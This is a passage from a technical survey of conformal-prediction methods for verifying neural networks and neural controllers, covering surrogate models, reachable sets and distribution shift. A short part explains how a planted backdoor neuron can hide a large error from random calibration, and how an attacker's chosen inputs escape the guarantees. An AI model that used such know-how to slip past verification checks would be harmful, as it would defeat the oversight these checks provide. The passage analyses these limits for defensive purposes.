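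Neither guarantee implies the other. VeriVITAL points out that smoothing would apply to the original network only at σ = 0 (no noise), where the radius would also be zero. The conformal method therefore has an advantage if an engineer plans to deploy the original network.

The small size of a typical random perturbation probably explains much of the gap. A Cityscapes image has 1,024 × 2,048 pixels and three colour channels, or about 6.3 million values. If W is uniform over the ball of radius 0.82, a random perturbation is spread across all of these values, so each typically changes by about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than a tenth of one brightness step out of 255. Smoothing at the same setting adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of the scale. It is unsurprising that labels change less often under an invisible perturbation than under such heavy noise. The small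 changes would also explain why the conformal percentage barely rises when the radius becomes five times as large.

An attacker can put the whole perturbation into a few pixels or into whatever change the network is most sensitive to. The smoothing guarantee covers these attacks, but random calibration inputs almost never resemble them. The table is therefore good evidence that random perturbations of this size rarely change HRNetV2's labels, but not that the conformal method is better at certifying robustness to attacks.

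It is not evidence for surrogates either, because the conformal figures come from the plain box. Hashemi and colleagues found that the surrogate-based method gave about the same results here, so they used the box, which was faster at 3.5 minutes per image. The results may be similar partly because the way they decide pixel verdicts ignores the hull's shape. It may also be that such small perturbations barely move the scores, so even a loose box is narrow compared with the gap between the top two classes at most pixels.

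## Networks that steer a control system

A segmentation network handles each image separately, so an error on one image has no effect on the next. But a controller's action moves the vehicle, which changes the next camera image. If a surrogate steers slightly differently from the large network, the vehicles they control drift apart, and the two networks then receive different inputs.

How far the vehicles drift depends on the loop as well as on the size of the errors. Suppose they start in the same position. At each step, the difference between the two actions moves them apart by at most 0.01, and the loop multiplies the gap they already have by a factor a. The gap d then follows

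d_(t+1) = a d_t + e_t, with |e_t| ≤ 0.01.

After 30 steps, the gap is at most 0.01 × (1 + a + a² + … + a²⁹). This limit is 0.096 if the loop corrects deviations with a = 0.9, 0.30 if a = 1, and 1.64 if a = 1.1. The same error in the actions can therefore produce a gap 17 times as large in one system as in another.

A verifier for control systems follows the same loop. It starts with a set of states, computes every action the controller could take in them, uses the equations of motion to find the next set of states, and repeats. These sets form a reachable tube. For a controller that works from images, the verifier would also need a formula for the image the camera records in each state, and usually nobody has one.

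### Small controllers in place of a large one

In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues filled this gap with a generative network that produces an image from a state, and verified it together with the controller. The result holds only if the generated images are close enough to real ones. In work they published in 2023 and revised in 2024, Geng and colleagues avoided images by using small surrogate networks that take the physical state directly, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. Their large networks have 10 or 12 convolutional layers and take a 64-by-64 image and a velocity, while each surrogate has two layers of 20 neurons.

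The training data for a surrogate come from running the large network from random starting states and recording the state and action at every step. The true state behind each image must be known, so the proposal is to collect the data in a test facility with extra position sensors. Once the surrogate is trained, the verifier needs the equations of motion but no images.

Training has two goals. The surrogate should imitate the large network's actions with a low mean squared error, and it should have a low Lipschitz constant. This constant is the smallest L for which

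‖c(s₁) − c(s₂)‖ ≤ L ‖s₁ − s₂‖

for all states s₁ and s₂ in the region, where c(s) is the surrogate's action in state s. If two states differ by 0.1, the actions differ by at most 0.1 L. A low L therefore keeps the verifier's range of possible actions narrow, so the tube grows more slowly.

The goals can conflict because a controller that reacts gently can't imitate one that reacts sharply. Each training step finds one direction that would reduce the error and another that would reduce L. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, the step goes midway between the two. If the angle is larger, the step follows the first direction after removing the part that would increase L.

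A single surrogate rarely imitates the large network well from every starting state, so Geng and colleagues train several, each for part of the starting region. The tool POLAR then computes a reachable tube for each surrogate. POLAR describes the surrogate's action as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the state plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error.

### Bounding the path or the action

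Geng and colleagues tried two ways to bound the difference between the controllers. The trajectory route runs both from the same random start and records the largest distance between the two machines at any time. The nonconformity score is

R = max over t of ‖s_large(t) − s_small(t)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in all the state variables. Calibration gives a bound β on this score. At each time step, the inflated tube contains every state within β of the surrogate's reachable set.

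The action route instead records the largest difference between the two controllers' actions, which gives a bound γ. At every step, the verifier widens the surrogate's range of actions by γ at both ends and computes which states the system could reach under the wider range.

The action route tends to produce larger sets because it must allow for errors that all push in the same direction. If the error in the earlier loop with a = 1 alternates between +0.01 and −0.01, the gap never exceeds 0.01, and the trajectory route would measure exactly that. The action route uses only the bound of 0.01 on the size of each error, so after 30 steps it still allows a gap of 0.30.

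The trajectory route is wasteful for a different reason: it uses the same β at every time step, even the first, when the two machines are in the same state. A separate scale for each time step, like the weights that Cleaveland and colleagues use for predicted paths, would reduce the waste. In Geng and colleagues' tests, only the final state had to be inside a goal region, so a score based on the final gap alone would have been enough.

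### Results on three simulated machines

The tests used three standard control problems. In the first, the controller has to bring a pendulum close to upright within 30 steps. In the second, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill within 60 steps, which it can do only by first rolling backwards to gain speed. In the third, called cartpole, the controller has 20 steps and must finish with the cart near its starting position and the pole on it nearly upright.

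Geng and colleagues divided the starting states into 64 regions for the pendulum, 72 for the car and 625 for cartpole. They ran 60 calibration trajectories in each region, which would total 37,500 for cartpole, although they report 76,800. With a failure probability of 0.05 (α in their notation, ε here), the rank is 61 × 0.95 rounded up, or 58, so the bound is the third-highest of the region's 60 scores. By the binomial formula, the confidence that a given bound reaches 95% coverage is only 58%.

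They then verified much smaller cells of starting states, about 40,000 for the pendulum. To find out which cells were really safe, they ran the large network from ten random starts in each and counted the cell as safe if all ten runs ended in the goal region. The comparison method was purely conformal, with the same trajectories and regions but no surrogate.

The table gives the results with ten surrogates for the car and four for each of the other machines. The true positive rate is the percentage of safe cells that the method verified. Precision is the percentage of verified cells that were safe.

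| Machine | Measure | Purely conformal | Trajectory route | Action route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | True positive rate | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Pendulum | Precision | 99.98% | 99.85% | 99.97% |
| Mountain car | True positive rate | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Mountain car | Precision | 99.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Cartpole | True positive rate | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |
| Cartpole | Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |

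The trajectory route verified more safe cells than the purely conformal method on all three machines. The action route verified more only on cartpole, and far fewer on the other two. The paper's text states that the purely conformal method has a lower true positive rate than both routes, but the action route's results on those two machines contradict this.

The number of surrogates mattered most for the action route. With one surrogate, it verified 6.0% of the safe pendulum cells and 10.5% of the safe car cells. The trajectory route with one surrogate also fell behind the baseline on the pendulum, at 46.6%, but on the car it did as well as with ten.

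Geng and colleagues also ran tests in which they added random noise to the pendulum's state before generating each image. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the trajectory route's true positive rate fell from 79.4% to 52.7%, but its precision stayed at 100%. This would be expected if the noise makes the large network harder to imitate and calibration therefore produces a wider bound.

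The failure probability of 0.05 does not guarantee a precision of at least 95%, although the paper says it does. Coverage is an average over a region, and each pendulum region contains 625 cells. A bound with 95% coverage could fail for every starting state in 31 of those cells, and the method might verify all 31. The high precision is therefore an experimental result. It is also approximate, because a cell in which 5% of starting states fail has a 60% chance of passing all ten test runs.

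### From a random start to the whole tube

The paper's main theorem is stronger than calibration can support. It states that the inflated tube contains the large network's entire reachable tube, which includes the trajectories from every starting state, with probability at least 95%. Calibration covers only the trajectory from a random start. The proof in the appendix begins with a random start and then applies the same confidence to a reachable set containing all the trajectories, without justifying this step.

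A simple case shows that the step fails. Let the starting position be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the surrogate keep the machine where it is. The large network does the same, except from starts below 0.01, where it moves the machine 10 units to the right. The trajectory score is then 10 for 1% of starts and 0 for the rest. The bound is the third-highest of 60 scores, so it is 10 only if at least three calibration starts fall below 0.01, which has a probability of 2.2%. Otherwise the bound is 0, and the inflated tube leaves out the states near 10. The inflated tube therefore contains the whole reachable tube with a probability of only 2.2%, below the theorem's guarantee of at least 95%.

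A weaker statement does follow by the same argument as the combination theorem. With probability at least 95% over the calibration starts and one new start, the large network's trajectory stays inside the inflated tube at every time step.

The appendix makes a similar mistake with multiple regions. It takes the union of the events "this region's tube is contained", which occurs when at least one tube is contained, but the theorem requires all of them to be. The weaker statement still holds here too, because a random start belongs to only one region, and if every region has 95% average coverage, so does the whole. But claiming that all the regional bounds hold together would require a correction.

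According to the paper's last theorem, there is a 95% probability that every starting state verified as safe is safe. This conclusion doesn't follow either, because it relies on the same inference from a random starting state to all starting states.

For the action route, the formal definition compares the large network's action in its own run with the surrogate's action in the surrogate's run, so the two machines may be in different states. The algorithm in the appendix instead evaluates both controllers on the states from the large network's run.

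The algorithm uses the correct condition, which compares the two networks' actions in the same state. A Taylor model ties each action to the state in which the controller takes it, so the large network's action has to be within γ of the surrogate's action in that state. If this holds at every step, a trajectory inside the tube at one step is also inside it at the next, and by induction it never leaves.

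### Error bounds that vary with the state

Many vehicles use a large perception network to estimate their position from an image and a small controller network to act on the estimate. The surrogate for the perception network is the true position, and the approximation error is the difference between the estimated and true positions. A verifier can analyze the controller and the equations of motion if it has a bound on this error.

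*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* divides the states into M regions and calibrates a separate bound on perception error for each, because these errors often depend on where the vehicle is or how it is moving. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed. A trajectory's score in a region is its largest perception error there. Each region's bound fails with probability at most 0.05/M, so by the union bound, all of them hold along a random trajectory with at least 95% probability.

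A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions. It starts with many random divisions, keeps the best half, and combines and alters those to make new ones. The best division has tight bounds in the regions that trajectories visit most, especially in the early steps. Because an early error has more time to grow, the weight of an error falls by 10% with each time step. The tests used 500 trajectories to choose the regions and another 1,500 to calibrate the bounds, so the choice of regions did not affect the guarantee.

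The test case was again the mountain car, now with 400-by-600-pixel images. With one bound for the whole track, the widest reachable set over 90 steps was 0.939, more than half the length of the track. Dividing the track into seven regions, each with its own bound, reduced this to 0.115. The main competitor, Cleaveland and colleagues' method, gives each time step its own bound, and its widest set was 0.225.

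*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) repeated this comparison more fairly by varying how many trajectories the time-based method used to choose its weights. The time-based method's best result improved to 0.177, which reduced the advantage of seven regions from 49% to 35%. Verification with seven regions took 256 hours of computing, compared with 48 for the time-based method. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the verifier has to follow each part separately, and every part can split again later.

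They also applied the method to a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A perception network uses 21 LiDAR distances to estimate the car's position and heading relative to a planned path, and a filter smooths the estimates. The controller always turns the wheels fully left or fully right, so the verifier has to split a set whenever that set allows both steering directions.

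The gains here were much smaller. With nine regions, the reachable sets over 50 steps had a total area of 2.456 square metres and the car stayed at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with best time-based figures of 2.469 square metres and 19.99 cm. The regional bounds covered 97.5% of test trajectories, above the 95% target, which suggests that the union bound made them somewhat looser than necessary.

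The verifier limits the number of branches by merging those with similar sets into a larger set that contains them all. A limit of 25 branches reduced the computing time from 212 hours to 49, but the guaranteed distance from the wall fell to 9 cm. With a limit of 100, the verifier took 109 hours and still guaranteed the full 20.95 cm. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the number of branches has grown much, so later merging doesn't affect this distance.

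In the mountain car experiments, the perception network was trained on sharp images and tested on blurred ones. But the calibration trajectories contained the same blur, so the experiments did not check whether the guarantee holds when conditions change between calibration and use.

### Learned models of the dynamics

All the methods above need the system's equations of motion. When these are unknown, a surrogate can approximate the system itself, as in Hashemi and colleagues' 2023 method for partly random systems. Even a perfect surrogate cannot predict random motion exactly, so the conformal bound has to cover the randomness as well as the surrogate's error.

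PCA-DDReach (2025) adds principal component analysis to choose the directions in which to measure the errors. This helps when errors in different variables are correlated. Suppose errors in position and velocity lie close to a diagonal line, extending up to 1.4 in each direction along it and 0.1 to either side. A box aligned with the axes needs sides of about 2.1 to contain them, giving an area of about 4.5. A box turned to follow the diagonal has sides of 2.8 and 0.2, and an area of 0.56.

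These learned surrogates raise a question about the controller. An engineer may collect data with one controller and later want to verify another, which would drive the machine into different states. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, propose a score that depends very little on the controller. Their surrogate is a linear model,

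x(k + 1) = A x(k) + B u(k),

where x is the state, u is the controller's action, and a least-squares fit to training trajectories gives the matrices A and B.

For each calibration trajectory, the model starts from the true starting state and is given the actions that the controller took. The score is the largest gap between the predicted and actual states at any time, with each variable's gap divided by its standard deviation on the training data. Because the model is given the actions, the gap comes only from random disturbances and the model's inaccuracy. The verifier then computes the states the model could reach under every permitted action and adds the error box.

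They choose the rank from the binomial sum. With 100 calibration trajectories, the second-highest score gives 95% coverage with at least 95% confidence. Over 1,000 repeated calibrations, its coverage fell below 95% in 3.7% of cases, which matches the rate calculated from the binomial sum. With the usual rank, which guarantees coverage only on average, coverage fell below 95% in 44.2% of cases.

The main test ran a linear system with five state variables for five time steps. Huang and colleagues calibrated on trajectories with random starting states and random actions, then changed the starting states, the controller, or both. They compared their method with two that measure the states directly. One scores how far the states lie outside the model's reachable set, and the other puts a box around the observed states. The table shows the percentage of test trajectories that stayed inside each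 method's sets at every time step.

| Test trajectories | Prediction error | Distance from model's set | Box around states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at the corners of the starting set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts and extreme constant action | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The direct methods fail because random starts and actions rarely drive the system to the edge of its range, so calibration doesn't include the states that a more extreme controller produces. The prediction-error method allows for these states from the beginning, but its sets are larger. Its final set had nearly six times the volume of the others, making it about 40% wider in each of the five dimensions.

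The formal guarantee still covers only trajectories like those used for calibration. Huang and colleagues show that it extends to any controller if one widens the threshold by twice a limit on how much the model's inaccuracy can add to the score. They leave calculating this limit to future work. They also tested changes of controller only on a linear system, where a linear model can be very accurate. Their version for nonlinear systems uses a separate linear approximation for each time step, but they tested it on a system without a controller.

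### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The methods described so far take the controller as given. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train the controller together with a neural network that predicts the next state. Their algorithm, ReCORS, rewards the controller for doing its task and penalises it when the predicted states, widened by an estimated error bound, could become unsafe. Training starts with a short time horizon, which grows by one step whenever the controller passes the safety check, or after a fixed number of training rounds.

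Training uses only an estimate of the conformal bound, because an ordinary quantile has no useful gradient. The actual calibration happens after training, on 1,000 new trajectories, and gives a bound on the prediction error at every step, with 90% coverage of the whole trajectory. Ma and colleagues then draw 2,000 new starting states. From each one, they predict the trajectory, put the error bound around every predicted state, and check whether the resulting tube avoids all unsafe states. The surrogate predicts a single path from each known start, so the verifier doesn't need to compute a reachable set for a whole region of starts.

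On cartpole, ReCORS kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five other training methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On two drone tasks, two of the other methods did about as well on safety, but only because their drones had learned to hover in place and never reached the target.

The guarantee combines the calibration with the results for the sampled starts. If a share v of N sampled starts pass the check, the theorem gives

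probability of safety ≥ ( v − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

The square root allows for sampling error. Ma and colleagues use α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With N = 2,000, the square root is 0.03. Even if every start passes, the guaranteed probability is at most 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83%, which is low for a safety guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the conformal bound has 90% coverage from every starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees that coverage only on average over starting states. The failures could be concentrated among the states that pass the check, in which case multiplying by 1 − α is unjustified.

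Adding the failure probabilities repairs the argument. A trajectory can become unsafe only if its tube includes unsafe states or the trajectory leaves its tube. If the calibrated bound really has 90% coverage, the probability of safety is therefore at least v − 0.03 − 0.1, with 95% confidence. When every sampled start passes, this gives 87%, which is better than the original 83% because the 5% now lowers the confidence instead of the probability. Replacing the square root with an exact binomial limit would raise the 87% to almost 90%. The original formula gives too high a bound only when fewer than about 72% of the sampled starts pass. If half of them pass, it gives 40%, while the repaired version gives 37%.

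## Inputs that differ from the calibration samples

The coverage guarantee applies to new inputs from W, the distribution that the calibration samples came from. In use, a network's inputs may come from a different distribution, for example because a camera lens gets dirty, a simulator left out the wind, or someone searches for an input that makes the network fail. An engineer can correct the guarantee for small changes in the distribution, but not for an attacker who can pick any input in the input set.

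### An error that calibration misses

One extra neuron is enough to hide a large error in a rarely sampled corner, like the one in the earlier "dog" example. Let the inputs be pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1, let W be uniform, and let x₁ be the value of the first pixel. For any surrogate g with one output, define the large network as

f(x) = g(x) + 10,000 M max(0, x₁ − 0.9999).

The two networks agree unless x₁ is above 0.9999, which happens with probability 1 in 10,000. Above that point, the approximation error rises linearly, and at x₁ = 1 it reaches a value M that can be arbitrarily large.

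With probability 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 45%, a calibration set of 8,000 inputs contains none from the region, so all the scores and the error bound are zero. If the engineer uses the second-highest score, as Hashemi and colleagues did for three of their segmentation networks, the bound is also zero when exactly one calibration input is in the region, which raises the probability of a zero bound to 81%. When the bound is zero, the inflated reachable set is no larger than the surrogate's reachable set, even though setting a single pixel to full brightness changes the output of f by M.

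As in the earlier example, the guarantee still holds, because a bound of zero covers 99.99% of inputs from W. A calibration set of 100,000 inputs would almost certainly reveal the neuron, but would miss it if the region were narrow enough. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a neuron. However, someone can plant a backdoor in a network so that a chosen pattern changes its output, and a backdoor can behave much like this neuron.

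### Uniform sampling is a choice

The input set defines which inputs an attacker may use, and the distribution W specifies how often each one is assumed to occur. Hashemi and colleagues take W to be uniform, which makes it easy to sample and favours no part of the set. But this is a modelling choice, and attackers have good reason to favour the parts where the network fails.

Uniform samples also look more alike than one might expect. Hashemi and colleagues' test with 784-dimensional inputs used the input set [0,1]⁷⁸⁴, which contains every 28-by-28 greyscale picture, including an all-black one and every possible handwritten digit. A uniform draw looks like television static. Its average brightness is 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the chance of an average above 0.6 is less than one in 10²⁰. Almost certainly, nothing resembling a digit appeared among the test's 200,000 calibration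 inputs or the million inputs used to confirm the coverage.

An engineer worried about attacks can choose a different W, because conformal prediction works with any distribution, including the output of an attack program. The program might start at a random input, change it step by step in whatever direction increases the error, and record the final score. If every run starts independently and follows the same rules, the final scores are independent draws and the rank argument applies. The resulting bound covers most of the inputs that this program would find. It gives no guarantee against a better program, and this program could still miss the neuron above, because the error is flat outside the region and no direction increases it there.

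### Covering every input

To get a bound for every input, one needs a limit on how much the error can change between samples. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for q, so that for a single output

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L × (the largest difference between x and x′ in any one input value).

If every point of the input set lies within a distance r of some sample, then for every x in the set

|q(x)| ≤ (largest error among the samples) + L r.

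This bound involves no probability, but it requires too many samples. On [0,1]⁷⁸⁴ with r = 0.25, each sample covers at most a cube with sides of 0.5, which fills 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the set's volume. Covering the set therefore takes at least 2⁷⁸⁴ samples, a 237-digit number.

Even that many samples would only halve the term L r, because a single sample in the middle of the cube already covers the whole set with r = 0.5. In the one-neuron example, where the worst error is M, L is at least 10,000 M, so L r would still be at least 2,500 M. The method is practical only with few input variables. For two variables scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such as a pendulum's angle and velocity, 2,500 samples on a grid reduce r to 0.01.

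The constant L is also hard to find. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but usually a very loose one. For example, if one layer doubles one number and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing. Their true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is over a million. L is the Lipschitz constant of f − g, so finding it requires analysing the large network, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. Methods that manage this can give certified worst-case error bounds.

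### What sampling alone can recover

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* proves that a related problem requires a number of samples exponential in the number of dimensions. In that problem, a system with n state variables starts somewhere in an initial set and moves under fixed equations for a time T. An estimator must reconstruct the reachable set to within a Hausdorff distance r, using only the end states from N random starting points.

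The paper first gives conditions under which coverage can lead to this kind of accuracy. The initial set must have no thin spikes, and the sampling density must be at least a fixed fraction of the uniform density everywhere in it. The equations must have a Lipschitz constant L, so the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(LT). Each sample then has at least a certain probability of landing within r of any given reachable point, and with enough samples, every reachable point will probably have a sample that close. The number of samples that suffices grows roughly as (R e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set.

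The second result is a lower limit for every possible estimator. If

N < ½ (R e^(LT)/2r)ⁿ ln(1/2β),

then for some system that meets the conditions, the estimate is off by more than r with probability above β. The theorem requires r to be fairly small compared with R. With R = 20r, β = 0.05 and no stretching by the dynamics, the limit is about 1.15 × 10ⁿ samples. That is 115 for two state variables and more than a trillion for twelve. If the dynamics can double distances, the limit for twelve variables is 4,096 times higher.

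The proof uses two initial sets, each the same ball with a small hole in a different place. A sample from one set distinguishes it from the other only if it lands in the other's hole. With too few samples, probably none lands there, and no estimate can be within r of both reachable sets because they differ by more than 2r.

The theorem limits accurate reconstruction, not safe enclosure, so this hard case matters less for verification. A verifier could fill in both holes and get a set that contains either reachable set, which is safe even though its Hausdorff error is too large. The theorem also concerns systems with as many final variables as initial ones, whereas a classifier may turn 784 inputs into two scores. The one-neuron example is more directly relevant to enclosure because it shows that without a limit on how fast f can change, no finite number of random samples is enough.

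The paper also tests whether choosing samples adaptively helps, using simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables. According to the fitted slopes, halving the error takes about 12 times as many uniform samples with four variables and 65 times as many with eight. An adaptive method that searches for informative end points reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. Because the factors are smaller, the method's advantage grows each time the error is halved, although the paper describes the improvement as one in constants and not in scaling. The lower limit applies only to independent samples, so it doesn't rule out such gains.

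### Attacks that start from a random input

A guarantee between these extremes covers random inputs that an attacker may then change slightly. If the nonconformity score has a Lipschitz constant K, changing the input by d raises the score by at most K d. So if R_ℓ is the calibrated bound on the score, R_ℓ + K d bounds the score for at least 1 − ε of random inputs, even after any change of size up to d.

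Massena and colleagues use this idea for classifiers, where conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels. They train networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design, so the extra term is easy to calculate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they aimed for 90% coverage under any change to an image of Euclidean length up to 0.02. Their sets had 111 labels on average and contained the correct label 97.4% of the time. A competing method based on randomised smoothing returned all 1,000 labels for every image.

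Using the same idea for an approximation error would require a Lipschitz constant for the error score. This is reasonable if both f and g are designed with small Lipschitz constants, but most large networks are not. In the one-neuron example, even d = 0.001 would add 10 M to the bound. The guarantee would also not cover inputs far from every typical draw, such as a handwritten digit when W produces static.

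### Correcting for a limited shift

Many changes in the inputs don't involve an attacker. If the new distribution V is close to the calibration distribution W, robust conformal inference can allow for the difference by calibrating at a stricter level.

The simplest version uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under V and its probability under W. If this distance is at most ρ, the probability that the score exceeds the bound is at most ρ higher under V than under W. A bound with coverage 1 − ε′ under W therefore has coverage of at least 1 − ε′ − ρ under V.

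If the target is ε = 0.01 and the shift is at most 0.005, the engineer calibrates at ε′ = 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. For 95% confidence, the smallest calibration set grows from 299 to 598 inputs. With a shift of 0.009, ε′ is 0.001 and the set needs 2,995 inputs. With a shift of 0.01 or more, no finite bound can be guaranteed without further assumptions, because the shift alone could cause as many failures as ε allows.

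*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops the method for a wider family of distances called f-divergences. Because f already denotes the network, the formulas below use φ instead. For a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, the divergence of V from W is the average of φ(v(x)/w(x)) over inputs x from W, where v and w are the densities of V and W. Total variation uses φ(u) = |u − 1|/2, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence uses φ(u) = u ln u.

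For coverage, only two outcomes matter: the score is either within the bound or above it. Merging outcomes in this way never increases an f-divergence. If the probability of being within the bound is c under W and z under V, and the divergence is at most ρ, then

c φ(z/c) + (1 − c) φ((1 − z)/(1 − c)) ≤ ρ.

The smallest z that satisfies this inequality is the worst coverage possible under V. The engineer finds the c at which this coverage equals the target and calibrates at ε′ = 1 − c. For total variation, the left side simplifies to |z − c|, which gives the subtraction used above. With a target of 99%, ε′ is about 0.003 for a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.005 and about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for a divergence of 0.1. The smaller ε′ requires about six million calibration inputs.

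An engineer who knows V can reweight the calibration scores instead of preparing for the worst case. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each score a weight proportional to v(x)/w(x). For example, if bright pictures are twice as common under V as under W, each bright calibration picture counts for more. The engineer must know this ratio or estimate it accurately, which can be done from unlabelled inputs. For a surrogate, it's usually simpler to draw a new calibration set from V and run f and g on it. Weighting is more useful when f is slow or the engineer cannot collect new outputs.

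Both corrections can fail in high dimensions, even when the change looks trivial. Let W be uniform on [0,1]⁷⁸⁴ and V be uniform on [0,0.99]⁷⁸⁴. Nobody could see the difference, but only 0.04% of pictures from W have every pixel below 0.99, so the total variation distance is 0.9996. Weighting would discard all but about three of 8,000 calibration inputs drawn from W.

The score distribution may shift much less than the input distribution. For example, slightly darkening an image might barely affect the approximation error. It is therefore better to measure the shift in the scores when possible.

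### Tests on shifted systems

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh consider an engineer who calibrates on a simulator but wants a guarantee about the real machine. As in PCA-DDReach, a surrogate predicts whole trajectories. A robust conformal bound then widens the surrogate's reachable set.

In the tests, a second simulation with more random noise stands in for the real machine. One system is a quadcopter with twelve state variables that hovers for five seconds. The other is a time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, an unstable system in which nearby trajectories quickly separate. The table gives the percentage of shifted trajectories whose score was within the bound. The ordinary bound uses the target itself, with no adjustment for the shift.

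| System | Target | Shift allowed | Shift measured | Robust bound | Ordinary bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, noise variance × 1.8 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, noise variance × 2.2 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator, noise variance × 1.9 | 77% | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The robust bound reached its target coverage in every case, while the ordinary bound always fell short. For the oscillator, the ordinary bound's coverage fell by about 21 percentage points, roughly the largest drop that a shift of 0.21 allows.

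The benefit of the robust bound didn't always carry over to the final reachable sets. For the quadcopter, all 10,000 test trajectories stayed inside the reachable set even with the ordinary bound, probably because the Minkowski sum made the set much larger than necessary. For the oscillator, 95.9% stayed inside with the robust bound and 56.5% with the ordinary one.

The robust guarantees are also weak. The quadcopter's bound was calibrated at 95%, but a shift of 0.25 reduces the guaranteed coverage to 70%. To measure the shift, the three researchers ran 300,000 trajectories of the shifted system. An engineer who could collect that many from a real machine would do better to calibrate on them directly. Robust conformal inference makes more sense when engineers have an independent reason to believe the shift is small, or when they can combine a few real runs with many simulated ones to bound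 its size.

The paper's formula for total variation is slightly too cautious. It sets

ε′ = 1 − (1 + 1/m)(1 − ε + ρ)

and then also adds an infinite score to the list of calibration scores. Either step would account for the new input, so using both does so twice. With m = 8,000, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, this gives rank 7,962 instead of 7,961, a negligible difference.

A second set of experiments supports the correction less than it first appears to. In *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024) predicted the average reward that each of ten simulated robots would earn from a given starting state. They calibrated on starting states concentrated where their model's predictions were uncertain, then tested on states spread uniformly over the whole set. Coverage from ordinary conformal prediction fell below the 95% target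 for six robots, with a low of 91%. Robust conformal prediction with a radius of 0.02 reached at least 95% for all ten.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to the change in distribution. But in their test without a shift, coverage also fell below 95% for four robots, and it averaged 94.7%, compared with 94.8% with the shift. The shift therefore seems to have had little effect on average, and the robust version may have done better just because its intervals were wider. At a radius of 0.04, its intervals were more than three times as wide as the ordinary ones for one robot, but the same width for another.

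### Whether the correction covers chosen inputs

Hashemi and colleagues suggest that robust conformal inference can readily extend their segmentation guarantees from a uniform W to a worst-case distribution with modest extra computation, but they leave this to future work. They are right about the computation for small shifts. Their comparison with randomised smoothing used 921 calibration inputs for 99% coverage. Allowing for a total variation of 0.005 at the same confidence would take about 1,850 inputs, which would roughly double the running time.

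But "worst-case" here means the worst distribution within a small distance of W, and the distribution of an attacker who always submits one chosen picture is far from W. It gives that picture a probability of 1, while a uniform distribution over continuous pixel values gives it a probability of 0. The total variation distance is therefore 1, the maximum, and the guaranteed coverage falls to zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

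If each pixel can take only a few values, the divergence is finite but still too large to be useful. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with three possible values for each of 3,072 numbers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one chosen picture and the uniform distribution is 3,072 × ln 3, or about 3,375. Even a divergence of 0.1 required six million calibration inputs.

Robust conformal inference gives a valid guarantee if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 200 comes from an attacker and the others come from W. The total variation distance between this mixture and W is then at most 0.005, whatever the attacker does, so calibrating at ε′ = 0.005 keeps overall coverage at 99%. The guarantee may be useful to someone who cares about the average failure rate, but it doesn't protect the attacked inputs, because it would still hold if every attack succeeded.

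Adding noise to the inputs can bring an attacker's chosen input close enough to the calibration distribution for a useful bound. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) explains how this works for scores averaged over many noisy copies of an input, as in randomised smoothing. Two nearby pictures are different points, but the distributions of their noisy copies overlap, so a small attack causes only a limited shift between those distributions. For most divergences, including Kullback–Leibler, the resulting bound is looser than one calculated directly. Applied to a surrogate, this method would limit the average error over the noisy copies, but the error on the attacker's actual picture could still be large.

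## Retrained surrogates and repeated use of the calibration data

The coverage guarantee can fail even if every input comes from W. Engineers rarely stop after one calibration. If the first bound is too wide, they may train a better surrogate, try other scales or split the input set, and then calibrate again. Only some of these steps preserve the guarantee.

### What exchangeability requires

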